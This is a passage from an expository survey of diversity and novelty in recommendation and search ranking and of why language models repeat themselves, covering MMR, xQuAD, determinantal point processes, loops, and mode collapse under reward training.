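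The same formula can handle names the owner already has. If *S* starts with the three names in her notebook, the penalty also applies to any name that resembles Flour Power.

However, maximal marginal relevance only moves repeats down the list. If the owner asks for three names and the pool has only these three, she still gets The Golden Crust, in third place. A list of twenty drawn from a pool of twenty lines with only eleven ideas will contain nine repeats. To avoid padding the list, a system also needs a minimum score or the option to return fewer items than the user asked for.

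Carbonell and Goldstein tested maximal marginal relevance on five undergraduates, who searched with it and with an ordinary ranking without knowing which was which. Four chose maximal marginal relevance for a final search task. Three worked out that it was better for getting an overview and that the ordinary ranking was better for looking closely at related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein therefore suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 and raising it to about 0.7 after narrowing the query. Five people are too few to establish much, but the suggestion is sensible because it allows for the desire for variety to change during a search.

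### Covering what people might mean

Maximal marginal relevance compares documents with each other, on the assumption that similar ones serve the same need. Another approach first lists the possible needs. Someone who searches for "java" may want the programming language, the coffee or the island, and if the search engine can't determine which, its results should cover several of them.

Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, built a method of this kind called xQuAD. It represents a query's possible meanings as more specific queries *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, which Santos and colleagues took from the related searches and suggestions that three large search engines offered. The score of document *d* is

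(1 − λ) P(*d* | *q*) + λ Σᵢ P(*q*ᵢ | *q*) × P(*d* | *q*ᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 − P(*d*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ))

The first term is ordinary relevance. In the second, P(*q*ᵢ | *q*) is the importance of a meaning, such as the share of searchers who have it in mind, and P(*d* | *q*ᵢ) is how well the document serves that meaning. The final product is the probability that no document *d*ⱼ already on the list has served that meaning.

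Suppose 70% of people who search for "java" want the language and 30% want the island. The list already starts with a programming page that would satisfy 90% of the first group. A second programming page would satisfy 88% of them, and a travel guide would satisfy 60% of the second group. The coverage term is then 0.7 × 0.88 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 for the second programming page and 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.18 for the travel guide. The travel guide adds about three times as much, even though it serves a smaller group less well.

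The relevance term can still outweigh this. If relevance is the share of all searchers a page would satisfy, the second programming page has a relevance of 0.62 and the guide 0.18. At equal weights, the programming page scores 0.34 and the guide 0.18, and the guide moves ahead only when λ is above about 0.79. Equal weights therefore have different effects in xQuAD and maximal marginal relevance, so an engineer who switches from one to the other has to set λ again.

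Coverage suits ambiguous searches better than requests for many things. The bakery owner's request has only one meaning. A program could divide names into kinds, such as puns, places and products, and cover each of them. But after choosing All You Knead, it would rank every other pun lower, even though the owner would be glad to have several good ones. To prevent only true repeats, the program would need a separate category for each idea, so it would still have to decide when two names are the same idea.

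### Scoring a ranking for repetition

Engineers tune a search engine to raise its score on some measure, so they also need a measure that takes account of repetition. Clarke and colleagues supplied one, known as α-nDCG. (They use "novelty" for avoiding redundancy within a list, which is distinctness in the terms used here, and "diversity" for covering the meanings of an ambiguous query.)

The measure treats a document as a collection of nuggets, which are facts or other things a searcher may be looking for. A document gets (1 − α)ʳ points for each nugget it contains, where *r* is the number of earlier documents that contain it. With α at 0.5, a nugget is worth 1 point the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.25 the third. The measure divides each document's points by log₂(*k* + 1), where *k* is its position, because people are less likely to read far down a list. It then adds up the results and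 divides the sum by the total for an ideal ordering.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)" in a newspaper archive. The nuggets are the answers to six questions, such as the names of the company's ships and its private island. The table shows the measure, with α set to 0.5, applied to the articles as ranked by a standard formula.

| Position | What the article answers | Points | After the position discount |
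| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two new questions | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| 2 | One question, for the second time | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| 3 | The same question, for the third time | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Two new questions | 2.00 | 0.774 |
| 6 | One question, for the second time | 0.50 | 0.178 |
| 7 | One new question | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| 8 | One question, for the third time | 0.25 | 0.079 |

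The original ranking totals 3.80. The best order puts the articles from positions 1, 5 and 7 first, because together they contain every answer found in any of the articles. That order totals 4.34, so the original ranking scores 3.80 / 4.34, or about 0.88. A measure that just counted answers would give a repeat in third place the same credit as the only article about the private island.

In the derivation, α is the probability that a nugget is really in a document when a human judge says it is. A second document with the same nugget keeps some value because the judge may have been wrong about the first. That makes sense for facts in newspaper articles, but less sense for bakery names, because the owner can see that Daily Bread is on the list and gains nothing from a second copy. For her list, α should be 1, which gives repeats no points.

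The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about whether a technique works. In pseudo-relevance feedback, a search engine treats its top results as relevant and searches again with words taken from them. This generally improves scores on the traditional measures, but Clarke and colleagues found that it lowered scores on theirs.

### Scoring the whole set at once

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items, in which similar items seldom appear together. It starts from a table *L* with one row and one column for each item. The entry for items *i* and *j* is

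*L*ᵢⱼ = *r*ᵢ × *r*ⱼ × *s*ᵢⱼ

where *r* is relevance and *s* is similarity, which is 1 for an item compared with itself. The probability of choosing a set *S* is proportional to det(*L*ₛ), the determinant of the part of the table that concerns the items in *S*. For two items this is

det = *r*ᵢ² × *r*ⱼ² × (1 − *s*ᵢⱼ²)

For Golden Crust and The Golden Crust, the determinant is 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.061. For Golden Crust and Second Breakfast, it is 0.90² × 0.60² × (1 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.289. The second pair is nearly five times as likely as the first, even though its total relevance is lower.

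Geometrically, each item is an arrow whose length is its relevance, and similar items point in nearly the same direction. The determinant for two items is the square of the area of the parallelogram that their arrows form, so a pair scores well if both arrows are long and point in different directions. Two arrows in exactly the same direction enclose no area, so a pair made up of an item and its exact copy has a probability of zero, whereas maximal marginal relevance only gives the copy a low score.

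This also makes the determinant less sensitive to the high similarity scores that different ideas get in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas in answer to one prompt typically had embedding similarities of about 0.70, so the figure of 0.10 for two different names is optimistic. With 0.70, maximal marginal relevance gives Second Breakfast 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 and chooses The Golden Crust, which has −0.035. The determinant for Golden Crust and Second Breakfast falls to about 0.149, but this is still higher than the 0.061 for Golden Crust and The Golden Crust. The determinant uses the square of the similarity, so scores near 1 reduce it far more than middling ones do.

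For three items, the determinant is the square of a volume, and it reflects overlaps that don't show up in any single pair. Suppose Golden Crust and Crumb have a similarity of zero, and Golden Crumb lies halfway between them, with a similarity of about 0.71 to each. All three arrows lie in one plane, so they enclose no volume and the set has a probability of zero. Maximal marginal relevance uses only the largest similarity, 0.71, so its score doesn't reflect that the other two names together fully cover Golden Crumb.

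These methods don't help someone who wants repeats. A determinantal point process could never return ten labels reading FRAGILE, and its dice rolls would repeat numbers far too rarely.

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, applied the method at YouTube's scale. They argued that the usual rules of thumb for adding variety are poor models of how much variety users want, and reported that a determinantal model combined with a re-ranking step substantially increased short-term and long-term engagement. The method remains in use. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, studied a personalized version for pass Culture, a French scheme that gives young people credit to spend on books, concerts and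 other cultural activities. The scheme aims to broaden its users' cultural habits, so variety is part of its purpose.

### Why each addition is worth less

There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 items from 1,000, so a program can't compare them all. Most systems are greedy, meaning they add whichever item helps most at that moment and never revise earlier choices. This usually works well because additional items tend to have diminishing returns, although it could in principle go badly wrong.

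Ziegler and colleagues explain the idea with a favourite drink, for which most people would pay less for the second glass than for the first. In mathematical terms, a function *f* that gives the value of a set has diminishing returns if

*f*(*S* plus *x*) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* plus *x*) − *f*(*T*) whenever *T* contains everything in *S*

Under some ways of scoring a list, an item never adds more to the score after the list has grown than it would have added before. Counting the distinct ideas on the list is one example. Adding "Crumb" raises the count by one if that idea isn't on the list yet and by zero if it is.

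If *f* has diminishing returns and no item lowers it, a greedy list of *k* items is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible list of that length. The proof, which Radlinski and colleagues adapt to search results, starts from the gap in value between the current list and the best one. Adding all *k* items from the best list would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy choice is at least as good as that item, so at most (1 − 1/*k*) of the gap remains. After *k* choices, at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. For twenty items, that bound is about 36%, so the greedy list is worth at least 64% of the best one.

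A small example shows how greedy choices can miss the best set. Twelve people search for the same word, and the engine has room for two pages. One page satisfies people 1 to 6, another satisfies 7 to 12, and a third satisfies 3 to 9. The greedy program starts with the third page because it satisfies seven people. Its best second choice is the page for 7 to 12, which brings the total to ten. The first two pages together would have satisfied all twelve.

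No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in every case, unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. For simple lists, though, the greedy method often does better than its guarantee. If every line of the bakery list expresses exactly one idea, choosing a line with a new idea each time gives the largest possible number of ideas.

The guarantee covers xQuAD because adding a document can't reduce the coverage of a meaning. It doesn't cover the other two methods, because adding an item can lower their scores. The Golden Crust had a marginal relevance below zero, and adding Second Breakfast to Golden Crust lowers the determinant from 0.81 to 0.289. Greedy choices may still work well for both methods, but users have to test whether they do.

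### Learning variety from clicks

In each method so far, someone decides that variety matters and writes it into a formula, along with a measure of similarity or a list of meanings. Radlinski and colleagues showed that a search engine can learn much of this from people's clicks.

The system has a separate learning program for each position on the page. Each program picks a document for its position and records which of its choices users click. The system is built on the assumption that a user reads from the top, clicks on the first relevant result and stops. The program that picked that result gets one point, and the others get nothing.

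Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40 want the animal. Either of two car pages would satisfy all 60 people who want the car, and an animal page would satisfy the other 40. The program for the top position learns to show a car page. The program for the second position then gets 40 clicks if it shows the animal page but none if it shows the other car page, because everyone who wanted the car has already stopped reading. It therefore learns to show the animal page, even though it has no information about which pages are similar. Ranking by popularity would show both car pages and no page for the 40 people who want the animal.

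The second program learns what to add because it gets credit only when the items above its own have failed. Developers have since applied a similar principle to language models through set-level rewards, in which an answer's value depends on the other answers in its group.

A fixed rule stops the system from showing the same document twice. If the program for the second position picks the same document as the one above it, the rule replaces that choice with an arbitrary document, and the program gets no credit even if a user clicks on the replacement. But the system learns from clicks, not from a rule, that a second page on the same subject is of little use.

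Radlinski and colleagues tested two versions on simulated users. In each run, 20 users had about 6.5 different interests between them, and the engine showed five of 50 documents at a time. Both versions satisfied clearly more users than a ranking by popularity did. The simpler version tries every document at the top position a fixed number of times, keeps the best one, and moves on to the next position. With 1,000 tries per document, it nearly matched the best possible page, but it needed 250,000 searches to finish learning. It also can't adapt if users' interests change. The other version keeps learning. Even when interests change, it is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result, minus a loss from learning that becomes negligible over time.

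These simulations each repeated a single query, and few queries come up 250,000 times. The learning programs also treat every document as unrelated to the rest, so they can't apply what they learn about one car page to another. *Ranked Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2013) reintroduces document similarity to address this, which lets the method work with large collections.

Clicks may also be a poor training signal for some requests, because the model assumes that a user leaves after finding one good result. The bakery owner wants to compare twenty names, so the others are still useful to her after she finds one she likes. A system trained on single clicks would learn to offer many different owners one name each that they like, but not to give one owner a good set to choose from.

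*CAViaR* (2023) takes a less drastic approach for Facebook Watch, a video service. Its model learns how much a lack of variety reduces people's engagement with each video, then adjusts the video's score by that amount. In a live test, engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of daily users by 1.5%.

### Whether people like varied lists

Ziegler and colleagues asked people directly about their satisfaction, since engagement isn't the same thing. They worked with BookCrossing, a community of readers who exchange books, and started from two kinds of recommender. A user-based recommender suggests books liked by readers with similar ratings. An item-based recommender suggests books similar to those the reader has rated, where two books are similar if the same people tend to rate them alike.

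A program chose ten books from each reader's top 50. It ranked the books by predicted interest and by how much their topics differed from those of the books already chosen, then combined the two rankings. The weight given to topic difference ranged from 0% to 90%. Each of 2,125 readers rated the books on one list and then the list as a whole, an average of about 177 readers for each of the twelve combinations of recommender and weight.

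Accuracy fell as the weight on difference rose, both in the survey and in a separate test against readers' past ratings. But for the item-based recommender, satisfaction with the whole list rose until the weight reached 40%, then declined, and at 90% it was below its starting point. For the user-based recommender, variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction.

The result is weaker evidence than is often claimed that people prefer varied lists to accurate ones. The rise for the item-based recommender was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The changes to the lists were also modest. At weights up to 40%, no more than three of the ten books on average differed from the original list. An analysis of all the answers together produced a firmer finding, that readers' satisfaction with a list depended not only on how much they liked the individual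 books but also on how much of their range of interests they thought the list covered.

The survey tested for distinctness, but its measure of accuracy penalised novelty. Readers rated their interest in each book from 1 to 4, or said that they had already read it, which counted as 5. A list made up entirely of books the reader had already read would therefore have got a perfect average.

### When people want the familiar

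That scale can be defended, since a book someone chose to read was probably a good match. In many areas, people also want the same thing again. They replay songs and buy the same milk every week, and a music service that never repeated a song would annoy listeners.

However, people may want to buy an item again without needing it recommended. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop that recommends bananas. Almost everyone buys bananas, so the recommendation is accurate, but customers learn nothing from it. The same item could be useful on a list of the customer's regular purchases, where it saves a search.

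YouTube has tried to predict this for each visit. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, distinguish viewers who want to explore, meaning to watch a channel they haven't seen before, from those who want a familiar one. A model estimates the probability of each from past viewing, the current session and the time of day, without asking the viewer. The researchers trained it on pages labelled by what the viewer went on to watch.

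The system then fills the page one position at a time. At each step it assumes that the viewer has rejected everything above, and lowers the probability of whatever wish those videos served. Suppose that the viewer wants a new channel with a probability of 0.70. Also suppose that any video of the right kind has a 50% chance of pleasing the viewer, and that all the videos are of equal quality. If the viewer rejects a video from a new channel, Bayes' rule gives

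(0.70 × 0.5) / (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

The next table continues the calculation. (Two of the formulas in the paper cancel out if taken literally and would leave the probability unchanged, so this example uses the ordinary form of Bayes' rule.)

| Position | Probability that the viewer wants a new channel | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | New channel |
| 2 | 0.54 | New channel |
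| 3 | 0.37 | Familiar channel |
| 4 | 0.54 | New channel |

The same procedure would give a viewer who starts at 0.20 a page of mostly familiar channels. It adjusts the amount of novelty to the person and the moment, whereas a fixed λ would apply the same amount to everyone.

The predictions are useful but far from certain. Given one page where the viewer chose a new channel and one where the viewer didn't, the model gives the first a higher probability 73% of the time. Viewers were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps because they had caught up with their usual channels. Those who tended to watch videos to the end were less likely to explore. The same person's wish to explore varied a lot from hour to hour, but the daily average was fairly stable.

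In live tests, the method raised YouTube's measure of enjoyment by 0.09% and its number of daily users by 0.05%. These gains are small, but the comparison group already used a method similar to the 2018 determinantal model, and YouTube has so many users that even a slight change affects many people. The benefit also depended on matching recommendations to the viewer. On pages where the viewer's predicted wish to explore was fairly high, around the 80th percentile, the system showed about as many new channels as before, but people watched about 4% more from them.

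Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the adjustment. As it increased, the variety of what people watched and their engagement with new channels rose steadily, while the relevance of the recommendations steadily fell. The number of daily users was highest at an intermediate strength. At that strength, doubling the estimated chance that a video fits the viewer's wishes raised its score by only about 1.4%.

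The labels limit what we can conclude from these results. A viewer who hoped for something new, saw nothing appealing and settled for a familiar channel would be labeled as wanting the familiar. The results also depend on whether one counts channels or videos, since a new episode from a familiar channel is a repeat only if one counts channels. A model that predicts interest in familiar channels may therefore not be able to predict when someone wants to hear the same song again.

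### Recommenders built on language models

Language models can now score items from an existing catalogue or write recommendations directly. If a model only provides scores, a program can pass them to maximal marginal relevance, xQuAD or a determinantal point process, as it would scores from any other source. If a model writes a list of ten films in one go, there is no pool of scored candidates for a program to choose from, so the variety of the list depends on what the model tends to write.

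Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed recommenders that use language models and other generative methods in *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI*. They found that most research still aimed mainly at accuracy, and warn that this can confine people to repetitive content. In studies with further goals, the four main ones were diversity, fairness, safety and serendipity (welcome surprise). Novelty was in a secondary group with goals such as efficiency.

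One reason may be that novelty is hard to measure without knowing what each person has seen. A common substitute is popularity, on the assumption that people are less likely to know an obscure item. Ziegler and colleagues suggested taking the average popularity of the recommended items, with a lower average indicating less obvious choices. Another version averages

novelty(*i*) = −log₂(share of users who have already seen *i*)

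A film that half of all users have seen gets a novelty score of 1, and one that only one user in 1,024 has seen gets 10. But a devoted fan of obscure films may have seen the second and missed the first. Distance from a user's own history, which Vargas and Castells proposed, comes closer to measuring what is new to that user.

Popularity is an even less reliable measure of novelty when a language model writes the titles. Nobody has seen a film that the model invented, so the formula gives it an infinite score. An evaluator therefore has to confirm that each item exists before measuring its novelty. The evaluator should also check the list directly against the user's history, since the models in Sileo's tests recommended films from the history they had just received.

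Language models have one advantage over YouTube's system, which has to estimate from past behaviour whether a viewer wants something new. Users can tell a language model directly, for example by asking for "twenty songs for a long drive, mostly ones I know". The model still has to infer that the twenty songs should all be different, and it needs a record of what the listener has played to identify the familiar ones.

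## Why language models repeat themselves

A model can correctly interpret a request for twenty songs and still fail to produce twenty different ones. Repetition has at least three causes, which look similar in the output. In a loop, writing a phrase makes the same phrase more likely to come next, so it keeps repeating. In a long list, the model can lose count or run out of items it can recall. Separate calls can also all return the same high-probability answer, which is called mode collapse.

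The bakery owner's four versions of Rise & Shine could come from any of these faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a penalty on words already used can break a loop, but it has no effect across twenty separate calls because they don't share any text.

### Loops

Early language models often got stuck repeating the same phrase. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of texts written by people.

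Language models repeat themselves because each repetition of a phrase tends to make the next one more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this feedback effect for the vast majority of phrases they tested. Choosing tokens at random can break the loop. Their method, nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 95%, only 0.36% of continuations ended in a loop.

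"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" connects repetition to Grice's maxims. People avoid stating the obvious, so they keep writing things that a reader couldn't have predicted. A program that always picks the most likely word never does this.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective instead. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the word that came next in a human text. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of a set *C* of unwanted words, such as those already used:

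loss = −log p(correct next word) − α × Σ log(1 − p(*c*)), summed over each *c* in *C*

If the model gives an unwanted word a probability of 0.9, the second term adds 2.3α to the loss, compared with about 0.1α at a probability of 0.1. Another version of the method has the model write its own continuations and penalizes any word that belongs to a repeated run. Using both versions reduced the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 44.2% to 5.8% under greedy decoding, and from 52.3% to 1.3% under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going at once. In human-written text, the share was 0.6%.

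Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but they have returned in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A loop in one of these models uses up the rest of the output budget (*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, 2026), so the user may wait a long time and get no answer.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%.

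A perfect student would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the next useful step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then its most probable move, and under greedy decoding it may restate the fact forever. A higher temperature lets the student escape the loop, but it still takes the useful step only about 14% of the time, so its answers remain longer than necessary.

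An earlier explanation is that loops come from repetitive training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models loop more when their training text is repetitive, and that loops largely disappear if the model can't attend to repeated words during training. They argue that unlikelihood training works for the same reason. By this account, a student model trained on the output of a teacher that seldom loops should also seldom loop, but that isn't what happened with OpenThinker. Repetitive data may still contribute, because worked solutions are full of backtracking and checking, which are easy for a weak student to repeat.

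### Lists that lose count or run dry

A model can also return the wrong number of items without looping. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a letter or a word a stated number of times, from 10 to 100. When the instructions told the models to count with numbers or other markers, the best ones were highly accurate. Without that instruction, none counted systematically, and accuracy fell. GPT-5 and Gemini still came close to the target, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to write too many items. Every model's errors grew with the target.

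Those tasks mostly asked for the same item over and over, so they test counting but not variety. Hou and colleagues got similar results with mixed sequences of letters or words, but a list of bakery names is harder because the model also has to think of each item. Numbering the lines should help the model count in both cases, since it can read the last number and add one.

However, numbering the items doesn't keep them different. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open Gemma 4 models by asking for long factual lists, such as the 151 original Pokémon. The smallest model, answering without visible reasoning, fell into repetition in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans", so the list had the right number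 of lines but at most 48 different constellations.

The model seems to have run out of constellations it could recall with 41 still to list. A person in that position would probably stop and say so. A shorter list marked as incomplete would be more useful than one padded to 88 lines, but it would fall short of the number requested.

The most obvious fix is a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose any token it has already used. When one of the Gemma models wrote a program in the language Rust under a strong penalty, the code ran to the maximum length with broken syntax in 22 of 30 runs. The model replaced the real command "writeln!", which a program may need many times, with an invented one, "writable!". It also began to refuse requests with "I cannot help with thus". The penalty went too far by discouraging repetition of individual words, which people constantly repeat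 correctly.

Lazaridis and colleagues instead looked for parts of the network that promote loops. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single neuron eliminated loops on the prompts they had used to find it. With new prompts and random seeds, similar edits to four models reduced the number of looping runs from 46 to 12 out of 384.

However, the edits can't supply constellations missing from a model's knowledge. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models went on to what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, in which a model uses thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting a fact it can't recall. Missing knowledge may therefore cause some loops, although the experiments don't establish this.

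### The same answer from every call

Separate calls avoid both faults if each asks for only one short item, but they return the same few items far too often. NoveltyBench measured this repetition within single models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also looked for it between models. The researchers extracted about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models.

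In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. This figure overstates the repetition, because embeddings also give high scores to different ideas. The same caution applies to comparisons between different models, whose answers had average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues found scores near the lower end of that range for pairs with different ideas.

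Models from different companies and countries can produce the same wording. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". A bakery owner who asks several chatbots for names, hoping for variety, may therefore get some of the same ones.

Character names in fiction show this repetition especially clearly, because they are easy to count and almost any name would do. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, using eight generation methods. Under the ordinary method, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name, averaged over the models. Picking names at random from a list of 14 would give about the same rate.

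Each model tends to reuse particular names, such as Elara for Gemma and Elias for several others. Turning on visible reasoning didn't change which names they reused. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Someone reading a single story about Elias wouldn't notice a problem, which may be why quality checks that grade one answer at a time don't catch the repetition.

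### What reward training aims for

Mode collapse could be a sign that training went wrong, but some of it follows from training that succeeds. Reward training usually starts from a reference model, which can already follow instructions, and applies a penalty for moving away from it. Let π_ref(*y*) be the reference model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(*y*) the trained model's probability, *r*(*y*) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

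Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every answer. Differentiating with respect to π(*y*) gives that value:

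*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) − β = constant

Solving for π(*y*) gives the optimum:

π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

This is the only optimum, because the quantity that training maximizes is strictly concave, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out in its proof. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to compare any two answers, *a* and *b*:

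π*(*a*) / π*(*b*) = π_ref(*a*) / π_ref(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β)

If the two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 whatever the value of β, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.05, the last factor is exp(2), or about 7.4.

The table applies this to the three-name model used earlier to explain temperature, with β at 0.05.

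| | Rise & Shine | Daily Bread | Crumb | Chance that two calls agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| All three earn the same | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Rise & Shine earns 0.1 more | 92% | 6% | 2% | 85% |
| Crumb earns 0.1 more | 37% | 18% | 45% | 37% |

In the last row, reward training makes the answers more varied because the rarest name gets the extra reward. In practice, however, the reward often favours answers that were already common, partly because human raters tend to prefer typical text.

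Weak penalties make small differences in reward decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by exp(100), a 44-digit number.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. The conclusion is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but users will effectively never see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³, even in twenty billion calls.

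Without a penalty, maximising reward doesn't favour variety. If Rise & Shine, Daily Bread and Crumb all earn a reward of 1, every mixture of them has an average reward of 1. Giving Rise & Shine all the probability is therefore optimal, and so is splitting it evenly among the three.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied which of these optima training reaches. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer, the logarithm of the ratio between answers *i* and *j* changes at the rate

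*p*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ × *a*ⱼ

where *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is how far its reward exceeds the average. A common answer gets a larger push than a rare one that is equally good, simply because it comes up more often.

Suppose Daily Bread has a probability of 50%, Crumb has 30%, and useless names have the other 20%. The two good names score 1 and the useless ones score 0, so the average is 0.8. The push on each good name is its probability times the 0.2 by which it beats the average, which gives 0.10 for Daily Bread and 0.06 for Crumb. By the time the useless names have fallen to 1%, Daily Bread has about 78% and Crumb 21%.

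Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable and say the leader's advantage grows exponentially. In this example the collapse does eventually happen, but progress toward it keeps slowing, because the push depends on how far the good names exceed the average, and that margin shrinks as the useless names disappear. A training run of ordinary length might end well before one name takes over.

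Researchers commonly find that training on problems with checkable answers makes a model more likely to succeed in one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes this to the usual version of the KL penalty, which tends to make the model settle on one region of good answers, and proposes a different penalty to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues predict that swapping the roles of the trained and reference models in the penalty won't be enough, because the relative size of rewards and reference probabilities matters more. In their experiments, both versions of the penalty failed to preserve variety when used without other changes.

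### Where in training the variety goes

The reward formula does not cover the earlier part of post-training. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last stage rewards the model on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate these stages because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a copy from each one. They collected 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 copies, across 15 tasks, and measured variety in four ways. By one measure, 16 answers from the model before post-training were equivalent to about 3.4 different answers, and 16 from the finished models to about 1.8.

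Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which doesn't. Both went through the same three kinds of training, but with different data. Think imitated about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources. Its variety was down 38% after imitation and fell another 23 points in preference training. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think model after it had imitated the two teachers, and regained some variety from there.

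A third group of models was trained directly on checkable rewards, without imitation or preference training. These models kept 93% of their variety on average. This is a problem for explanations that attribute the loss of variety to reward training alone, although the models were not rewarded for creative writing and did not get better at it.

Hiding the reasoning made the Think model less accurate without restoring its variety, so the reasoning format doesn't seem to be the cause. Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because wrong answers are varied and better models give fewer of them. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test.

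Measured variety also depends on whether a test compares words or meanings. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became much more varied during post-training, while its stories became more alike in meaning.

Two other studies measured the same stages differently. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted how often one answer made up more than 65% of 30 replies. For Olmo 3, this happened on 17.8% of prompts before post-training, 35.8% after imitation, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% at the end. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured how far the answers of OLMo 2, an earlier version, were from a requested distribution. The next table converts all these results into each stage's share of the total change.

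| Study and model | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| Vo and colleagues, Olmo 3 | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| *Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, OLMo 2 | 41% | 44% | 15% |

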